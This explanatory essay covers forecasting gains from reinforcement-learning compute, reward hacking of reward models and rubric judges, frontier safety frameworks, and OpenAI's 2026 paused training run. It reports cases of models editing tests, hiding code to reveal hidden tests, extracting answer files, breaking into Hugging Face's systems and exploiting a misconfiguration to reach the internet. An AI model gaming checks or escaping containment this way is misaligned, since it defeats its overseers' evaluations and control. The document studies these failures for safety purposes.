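Programs can score any task with a checkable result, and checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Zeng and colleagues generate Sudoku puzzles by blanking out cells of a finished grid, and integration problems by differentiating a known function. Developers can therefore train a model on problems they couldn't easily solve themselves.

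An answer key gives the same answer the same score every time, so the score contains little noise. Test suites are less reliable because a program can pass the tests without completing the task. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that an outside evaluator found Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing its code.

The mathematics and code runs in earlier sections have the best-understood scaling curves of any reward source, but those curves don't show what happens when a developer adds tasks. More tasks of the same kind may add little. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on either 25,000 or 81,000 real programming problems. Both runs levelled off early, and the larger set didn't improve results in proportion to its size.

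Increasing the variety of problems helped more than adding more real ones. The team had a larger model write new problems, measured how often a student model solved each one, and used that rate to request a harder or easier version. With the same total training budget, adding 20,000 of these problems to 25,000 real ones gave better results on most of the programming measures than using 81,000 real problems. A forecast based on the number of training problems would have ranked these two runs in the wrong order.

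### Learned reward models

Helpfulness and good style cannot be checked against an answer key. Developers can instead ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model to predict their choices. They then use RL to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's scores are least reliable for answers unlike the ones people compared, and RL steadily moves the language model towards such answers.

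Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the consequences of optimising against an imperfect reward model at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of them to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

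The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. To measure how hard they had optimised, the team used d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. For RL, the gold score followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d).

For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, it followed

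R(d) = d × (α − β × d).

R is the gain over the starting model, α reflects the early rate of improvement, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that improvement. Both constants depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it.

In the RL formula, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. In the team's RL runs, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If true quality peaked at step 1,000, the whole gain would have been gone by about step 2,700. A developer who saw only the proxy score would have seen steady improvement throughout.

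The team chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. This was an advance prediction, but over a short range, because sixty times as many samples increased d by a factor of only 1.3. The team found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, the only score a developer normally sees. They also advised caution in extrapolating their results, because their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately and stronger ones might do so.

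*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the RL formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. But a quadratic in d fits about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

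√(min(log M, K)).

The smaller of the two terms limits the gain. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation can't increase the gain and mainly lets the model exploit the proxy's errors. More data helps only a little, since by this formula raising M from 30,000 to 300,000 increases the achievable gain by about 11%.

The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the scores across tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a related reweighting method instead of RL training, so they don't show how many GPU-hours a model would need to reach the limit.

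### Model judges with rubrics

A language model can also judge answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one question. A rubric for a medical question might require the answer to name a drug interaction and recommend seeing a doctor. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the weighted total becomes the reward. This method lets developers apply RL to medicine, scientific explanation, research reports and other open-ended work. Patel and AJ report that Alibaba used model judges in training Qwen-3, and that RL covered more than 20 domains.

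The quality of the judge strongly affects the curve. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models, not used in training, graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The team then calculated the share of criteria newly satisfied according to the training judge that all three panel models rejected.

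| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before RL | New credits rejected by the whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

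Most of the weak judge's mistakes were simple. It accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

Better judges solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a strong judge, then had strong models compare its answers with those from before RL, without a rubric. The strong models preferred the earlier answers. The trained model covered more of the required points but had become less accurate and less concise. Rubric scores can therefore rise with RL compute while general quality falls, even with a competent judge. The comparisons also relied on language models, though these agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agreed with one another.

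A forecaster who sees rubric scores level off could also mistake the limit of the rubric for the limit of the model, and a stricter rubric would then lead to further gains. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that, after 600 RL steps in one run, all eight answers to the same question received full rubric credit in 41.2% of cases. Because these answers had identical scores, the model could learn nothing from them. The judge had also rewarded answers for merely claiming to be correct.

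### Self-play

In self-play, one model writes tasks and another solves them, or one model does both. If a program can check the answers, the developer needs no human-written problems. For example, the task writer can supply a short program and an input, and the solver predicts the output, which can be checked by running the program. This scoring is as exact as an answer key, but the tasks may be trivial, repetitive or badly posed.

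Self-play removes one limit on the supply of tasks, but the task writer's ability can become another. Sancaktar and colleagues cite experiments by Zhao et al. (2025) in which training the task writer brought little improvement over training only the solver, and conclude that early gains level off because the writer is limited. The 2026 self-play study described earlier, which fitted the saturating formula, advised against relying on the fitted ceiling instead of long runs. There is therefore little evidence that self-play follows a stable curve.

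If models became much better at writing training tasks, forecasting would be seriously harder, because a model's own progress would then improve its training data. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a 2025 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said this could accelerate progress but doubted that it would happen within the following year. The essay guessed that building a new class of good environments would require a model able to complete 24-hour tasks with 80% reliability, which it expected in about three years. Zeng and colleagues also found that leading models of 2025 struggled to build environments, and wrote all 400 of theirs by hand.

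### Long agentic tasks

In an agentic task, the model uses tools over many steps, for example to fix a fault in a software project or book a room on a copy of a travel website. RL on these tasks can teach skills much closer to those used in a real cyberattack than RL on contest mathematics can. The score usually comes only at the end, so training has to judge the whole sequence of actions by a single success or failure. Broken websites, time-outs and faulty graders also add noise to the score.

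*EnvScaler* (2026) reports that RL in synthetic tool environments raised scores beyond what supervised fine-tuning had achieved in the same environments, but that smaller models were less robust to noisy rewards and generalised less well. A trial on a small model could therefore underestimate what a large model would gain.

Task length also affects forecasts that measure compute in GPU-hours. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated that an attempt at a software-repair problem from SWE-bench Verified took about 20,000 tokens, while an attempt at one of the newest training tasks took about 100,000. They expected this to reach half a million within a year. Each GPU-hour would then allow fewer attempts, as happened when R1-Zero's answers grew longer, and the forecasts would be wrong.

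Agentic training also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its working memory. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers have widened the range of tasks and environments while often keeping the same harness, and proposes varying the harness too. Forecasters therefore have another variable to hold fixed. Researchers do not appear to have checked any published curve for long agentic tasks as carefully as those from the mathematics runs.

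### How many tasks, and at what price

Developers need a steady supply of new tasks because a model stops learning from problems it has mastered. Khatri and colleagues' standard run repeated its mathematics problems about ten times in 16,000 GPU-hours. The run levelled off, though repetition alone may not explain why.

Zeng and colleagues showed that the range of problem difficulty affects how many training problems are useful, using a task that asks the model to sort a list of numbers. When they fixed the difficulty at a low level, the share of problems that produced a learning signal eventually fell to zero. With a very wide range of difficulty, the signal survived, but most problems were too easy or too hard to be useful. Far more problems stayed useful when they lengthened the lists each time the model solved 90% of the hardest current problems.

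They also tested whether adding kinds of environment helps more than adding problems. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 kinds of environment and tested them on 50 kinds not used in training. All four models improved with each increase in the number of kinds. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the gain came from variety.

*EnvFactory* (2026) reports a similar improvement on a test of tool use as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 and then 85. The paper describes diminishing returns because the second increase helped less than the first. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so constant returns would also produce a smaller second gain.

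Prices give a rough idea of how quickly developers can expand the supply of environments. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI's newsletter, gathered information from 18 people at environment companies and AI developers. Several put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible but rare. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack could cost about $300,000. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and AI, put simpler website copies at about $20,000 each and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them.

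Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030. Both are second-hand reports of plans, so they are poor evidence of what the companies bought.

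Some of the boldest claims about environments come from people who sell them. Erdil and colleagues work at Mechanize, which builds RL tasks, and their essay ends with a recruitment notice. They argue that a developer should spend heavily on each task because the compute to train on it costs so much:

- An attempt of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens costs $7.50.
- At 64 attempts per task, one training run costs $480 per task.
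- If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400.

Mechanize, which sells environments, predicted that companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. A faulty task does waste the compute spent on it, which is some reason to pay more for a good one. But Mechanize based its compute estimate on the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output, which may be well above the cost of generating it. Redwood Research, which doesn't sell environments, estimated that the compute for a hard software task costs roughly $10 to $1,000. Many of Barber and Denain's interviewees also sell environments, yet the prices they gave were mostly lower than Mechanize's forecast.

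Erdil and colleagues also expected developers to move away from program-generated tasks. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, at least for small models. With the same training set-up, training on their generated tasks beat training on DeepMath-103K by about 2 points. DeepMath-103K contains about 103,000 mathematics problems and took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build. Expensive tasks may still be necessary for professional work, which neither team tested.

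### What exploited scorers do to the measurements

A capability curve can fit the data very well and still be wrong if the model has learned to exploit the scorer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Averaging over more answers removes the noise but not the bias. If RL teaches the model to exploit the bias, the score rises with compute, perhaps very smoothly.

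*Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant bias in either judge shifts its scores but does not change their trend. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is learning to exploit the training judge. The paper's remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the criteria keep changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Both remedies change the reward, so a developer who adopts either one needs to refit the curve that relates capability to reinforcement-learning compute.

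Models can exploit the tests used to evaluate them as well as the training reward. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

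| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons doubled every four months, that difference would equal more than 18 months of progress, so a developer could not usefully place the model on a trend line.

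None of the three methods shows what the model could do without cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's skill, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. Some of the cheating is also direct evidence of a dangerous skill, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a test system resembles breaking into a computer.

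METR used other evidence to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, including the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. That was reasonable, but a trend can't give independent warning that a model has departed from it. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

### Purchases and pilot runs as forecasts

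A developer has to buy or build environments before it can train on them, so its purchases give some advance notice. An order for hundreds of simulated company networks would show that the developer intends to train skills useful for cyberattacks, but not how much the model will gain. Sancaktar and colleagues found that training on 81,000 problems did little better than training on 25,000, while Zeng and colleagues got a stalled model improving again by adding 400 new environments. So neither spending nor the number of tasks is a reliable measure of the gain.

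Outsiders would learn even less. Barber and Denain report that developers are building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and that sellers often don't know how customers use their products. Some customers use environments to produce worked examples for supervised fine-tuning rather than for RL.

Redwood Research argues that forecasts of overall progress can ignore new environments, because better environments already drove part of the progress of 2024 and 2025 and further improvements are needed just to keep the trend going. The steady rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index up to September 2026 is consistent with this view. But the argument is about the average over many skills, which can hide a sharp rise in one dangerous skill.

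Pilot runs are more informative. Before a large run, the developer could train a model briefly on the new environments and test it on kinds of environment left out of training, as Zeng and colleagues did. The developer could also have a stronger judge grade the same answers. Barber and Denain's interviewees already run a simple version of this pilot test, in which they want the current model to solve a new task in at least 2% to 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128.

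Small pilots seem to predict reward hacking better than capability gains. With the weak medical judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the share of wrongly credited criteria started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues found that models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence. These patterns might not hold for models that are much better at finding flaws, as METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests.

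The pilot also has to be long enough. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 and then got worse, so a 150-step pilot would have made the judge look adequate. On the programming puzzles described earlier, a short pilot would have missed the gain, because the pass rate plateaued for about 450 steps before it jumped. A developer can estimate the early slope on new environments from a pilot, but forecasting the ceiling still requires a long run on the same tasks with the same scorer.

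## Turning a forecast into a safety warning

A pilot run or a fitted curve protects people only if the developer has decided beforehand which results will make it act. The largest AI companies record these decisions in frontier safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to 2023 and counts twelve such policies. Companies typically test their models during training, before release and after release. Early warning depends mostly on the tests during training, which several companies at first scheduled based on compute.

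### Test intervals measured in compute

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to test for dangerous capabilities whenever effective compute had more than doubled, and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required tests after each fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework aimed for tests after each sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a maximum of three months between tests, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

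Each interval is based on an implicit forecast that a model that is safe at one test will not become dangerous before the next. The table converts the intervals into months at the two growth rates used earlier. The last column shows how far the score could rise between tests on the example log-linear curve, which gains about 29 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute.

| Increase in compute between tests | Months, if compute grows tenfold every four months | Months, if compute grows fourfold a year | Rise in score between tests (points) |
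|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.2 | 6 | 9 |
| Fourfold | 2.4 | 12 | 17 |
| Sixfold | 3.1 | 15.5 | 22 |

On such a curve, a company that tests at every fourfold increase would therefore have to set its warning threshold at least 17 points below the dangerous level, and lower if safeguards take time to build.

Whether RL compute counts depends on how the company defines effective compute. If the company adds up all training compute, a large increase in RL compute can produce a much smaller increase in the total. Suppose pretraining took 100 units of compute and RL took 1. If RL compute then grew a hundredfold, the total would rise from 101 to 200, just short of doubling. The score on the example curve would rise by 58 points, but no test would be due.

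In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic defined effective compute by test performance. A model's effective compute had quadrupled if it improved on relevant tests as much as it would have with four times the pretraining compute, so gains from RL counted in full. By this definition, Epoch AI's ninefold estimate puts o1 about three doublings ahead of GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, with little extra training compute. But a developer can't use this definition to decide when to test a model, because finding out that effective compute has quadrupled requires testing the model. Anthropic also required a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

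### The rules after the compute counts

OpenAI has since dropped its doubling rule. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests every frontier model it plans to release, any agent that substantially extends the frontier, and any update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. None of these triggers is based on the amount of compute. This may be because, as OpenAI observes in the framework, advances in reasoning can unlock capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm".

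The 2025 version still uses forecasts. OpenAI sets two danger levels, "High" for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm and "Critical" for models that could create unprecedented new ones. If OpenAI forecasts that a model could be dangerous before release, it picks a checkpoint during training and tests it. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, the company starts work on safeguards without waiting for a formal finding. Models forecast to reach Critical need extra safeguards during development. OpenAI does not specify a method for these forecasts or a limit on their error.

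Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around two kinds of document, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. So an accurate forecast of danger would not by itself commit Anthropic to stopping an RL run.

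Google DeepMind's 2025 versions replaced the sixfold interval with "early warning evaluations". Each evaluation has an alert threshold meant to flag when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The company can test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up. RL compute is not a listed trigger, but an unusually fast RL gain would be a reason to test sooner.

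Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) commit to estimating when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and to giving their assumptions and uncertainties. They also commit to running lighter tests at trigger points they define, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. Under the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning counts towards that total, so RL compute does too. But this threshold only determines which models the rules cover, and a model already above it can go through any amount of further RL without crossing it again.

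OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the EU code and a Californian law, does not use compute as a trigger point. Its examples of triggers are the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, and one reason for an update is further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities. The framework therefore takes RL into account through its effect on a model, after OpenAI has noticed that effect.

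The clearest promise to use scaling laws belongs to no company. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template marked "Example Draft", with blanks for the benchmark scores, the responsible committee and the outside auditor. METR wrote it for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. A developer that adopted it would do the following:

- fit scaling laws to forecast how much training compute its models need to exceed each threshold, and share the estimates with an auditor every three to six months;
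- once its models pass the early thresholds, run full tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months;
- before each larger training run, write a safety case, using scaling laws and test results, that the run will not cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards, and have a third party approve it;
- halt frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's capabilities.

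The template refers to "training compute" without separating RL from pretraining, so a developer could follow it and still miss a hundredfold rise in RL compute. The six-month limit partly covers this gap, since METR included it to catch improvements made after training. The four weeks are also long at the fastest growth rate, because RL compute would grow by 70% in that time, adding nearly 7 points on the example curve.

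### One warning, worked through

Suppose a developer has used 20,000 GPU-hours of RL compute and sets its warning threshold at a score of 0.70. At this level of compute, the log-linear curve from the earlier example and its saturating counterpart are still indistinguishable. The log-linear curve reaches 0.70 at about 74,000 GPU-hours, 3.7 times present compute, while the saturating curve, whose ceiling is 0.70, never reaches the threshold.

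The time left is d × log₂(3.7), where d is the time RL compute takes to double. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it doubles every 1.2 months, and the developer has about 2.3 months. If it grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, and the developer has about 11 months.

| Possible error | Time left, fast growth (months) | Time left, slow growth (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None, log-linear curve correct | 2.3 | 11.3 |
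| Present score is 2 points higher than measured | 2.0 | 9.9 |
| Slope is 10% steeper than fitted | 2.1 | 10.3 |
| Saturating curve is correct | No crossing | No crossing |

Ordinary errors in the score or the slope shift the forecast crossing date by days at the fast rate and by four to six weeks at the slow one. The choice of curve determines whether the forecast includes a crossing at all, and the growth rate changes the time left by a factor of five. The developer knows its plans for compute far better than an outsider does, and it can change them. Slowing an RL programme is therefore a direct way to gain time, even when the developer can't tell which curve is right.

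When a model reaches the 0.70 threshold, the developer is obliged to act, but the safeguards still have to be built. If that takes four months, the dangerous level must be far enough above the threshold that the model needs four more months to reach it. On the log-linear curve, that gap is 6 points if RL compute grows fourfold a year and 29 points if it grows tenfold every four months. With the faster growth, a threshold of 0.70 would be adequate only if the danger began at about 0.99 or higher.

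If the danger begins at a score of 0.76, the developer with fast growth would need a threshold of about 0.47, which its model passed at around 12,000 GPU-hours. The developer should already be building safeguards, whichever curve is correct.

### From a test score to a dangerous skill

The calculation assumes that the score measures the danger. OpenAI's framework uses automated tests, which stand in for a dangerous skill and have thresholds fixed in advance, and "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies, which check whether the automated results are right. Only the automated tests produce the regular series of scores that a forecast needs. OpenAI's governance framework says that some of these tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that a high score does not establish one. It also treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound,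 so a low score is less reassuring.

No developer appears to have used RL compute to forecast results on a cyberattack, biological-weapons or research-automation test, published the forecast, and then reported its error. Errors have so far been measured only on substitute tasks such as chess, where Shen and colleagues' formula missed the scores of their largest models by 4.8 points. Forecasting faces a different obstacle in each of the three fields.

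**Cyberattacks.** Models quickly reach the top score on cyberattack tests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra (later released as GPT-6 Astra) scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had leaked into training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with far less output. Two models are too few to fit a curve, however. With 20 tasks and one attempt at each, a score near 50% also has a standard error of about 11 points, equivalent to a factor of 2.4 in RL compute on the example curve.

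The best evidence on biological weapons risk comes from experiments with people. METR's template suggests giving non-experts safe tasks that resemble weapons work and comparing those who use the model with those who don't. Such a trial is too slow to repeat at every checkpoint, so a developer would forecast scores on a written test instead. Those tests may leave little room for a warning. According to the template, OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, already scored 73.1% on a set of laboratory-protocol questions where human experts scored 79%.

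OpenAI defines the Critical level of research automation in two ways. The first is a speed-up in research, sustained for several months, in which a generational improvement like the step from o1 to o3 takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and the danger would have lasted for months by the time the company could confirm it. The second, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", could in principle allow an earlier warning, but it needs a test that such an agent would pass and a slightly weaker one would fail.

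OpenAI has come closest to linking a scaling curve to dangerous skills through pretraining loss, which it had forecast accurately for GPT-4. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal measurements of this loss, also called log-perplexity, and argued that developers should use it to set shared safety limits. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and major capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been giving its models.

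Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7. But he admitted that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He also said it had not been obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level. A developer could thus forecast the loss to within a fraction of a per cent and still not know which safeguards to prepare.

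Perplexity also captures almost none of the gains from RL. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, so a limit on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of it. Pachocki lists the same weakness and proposes to base the limits on "perplexity and other measurements". Tracking gains from RL would depend mostly on those other measurements.

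### The held run at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI held back a large RL run for safety reasons. In July, agents in one of its cyber evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model that was not involved in the July attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

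The conclusion came from tests on a model that OpenAI had already trained. The company has published no earlier forecast of when Astra would reach the Critical level. It had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity only in February. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update that framework before any model reached the Critical level, but had not done so by 18 August.

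OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it trained and evaluated models at smaller scale. It wanted the smaller runs to show how the models behaved, whether the safeguards worked, and whether there was enough evidence that the models act as their developers intend (alignment). OpenAI did not describe these runs as points on a capability curve, and it has published no scores from them.

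OpenAI had to put new safeguards in place before the large run could go ahead. It isolated training more strictly from the internet and its other networks. It also expanded a monitoring system that checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. Staff who can't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, and wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

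OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and declared on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. The restart came about six weeks after the July attack, so a warning of 2.3 months would have been long enough for this set of safeguards. But these safeguards soon failed. In *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report of 23 October, Singh describes how an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration and gained limited internet access. Singh dates this to 2 September, while Press Trust of India gave 20 September. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed RL on 1 October.

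During that halt, OpenAI proposed a more formal rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier RL run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

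Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's training safety procedure. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent that the training team must answer. Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, each hold a veto. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

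The technical part of OpenAI's safety case covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under METR's template, a developer would instead argue from scaling laws that the next run won't produce the dangerous capability. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it can no longer make that argument because its models already have dangerous cyber skills. A safety case written before the run still needs a forecast of the model's capability, or at least an upper bound, because whether a sandbox is strong enough depends on how capable the model inside it will be at the end of the run.

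OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows another limit of capability forecasts. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model did worse than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within its authorised scope. A capability forecast would not have predicted this, because it extrapolates a score that measures what a model can do rather than how it tends to behave.

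### Checkpoints, smaller runs and wide margins

A developer that distrusts its fitted curve can test directly for the dangerous skill at checkpoints during training. These tests require no assumption about the curve's shape, but they detect the skill only after the model has acquired it, up to one checkpoint interval late. When a model learns a task suddenly, as in the programming puzzles described earlier, its pass rate can rise from near zero at one checkpoint to near 100% at the next. Checkpoint tests therefore protect best when the model is already well contained during training, so that a late discovery does little harm.

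**A ladder of smaller runs** might use a tenth of the planned compute and then a third. If the ladder has the same starting model and recipe as the large run, it gives little information about capability beyond what the large run's early checkpoints would give. It is more useful for trying out safeguards, as OpenAI did in August, or for comparing starting models of different sizes. Its results only partly carry over to the large run, because small or short runs can be misleading about a recipe's stability and eventual score, as they were in Khatri and colleagues' experiments.

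With **a wide safety margin**, the developer acts at a score well below the dangerous level, or whenever it can't rule the danger out. OpenAI says it does the second. It acted on Astra on 7 August and confirmed the Critical level 25 days later, so acting early proved justified. We can't tell from one case how often such alarms would be false.

The cost of a false alarm determines how wide the margin should be. Suppose an unnecessary hold costs F, and failing to hold when the danger is real costs M. If the probability of danger is p, holding is the better choice when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, which means when

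p > F / (F + M).

If missing the danger is twenty times as bad as holding unnecessarily, the developer should hold whenever p exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. In the worked example, a developer that thought the log-linear and saturating curves equally likely would have a p far above 5%, so it could hold without first settling which curve was right.

The same rule causes long delays when a developer applies it often. A developer with ten runs a year, each with a 5% chance of danger, would hold all ten, and nine or ten of the holds would be unnecessary. At two weeks each, the holds would take up about 20 weeks of the year. When RL compute grows tenfold every four months, a two-week pause leaves a developer with about 23% less compute than it would otherwise have had, which gives an advantage to a competitor that did not pause.

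Less disruptive responses make an early alarm easier to accept. If OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead were taken entirely from RL compute, it would set growth back by about twelve days at the fast rate and less than two months at the slow one, without a halt. A developer could start monitoring and hardening its systems based on an uncertain forecast, and halt fully only after a failed test at a checkpoint. OpenAI's 2025 framework already allows for part of this, since work on safeguards begins when a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

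Competition can also weaken the commitment. Under the same framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It would first have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.
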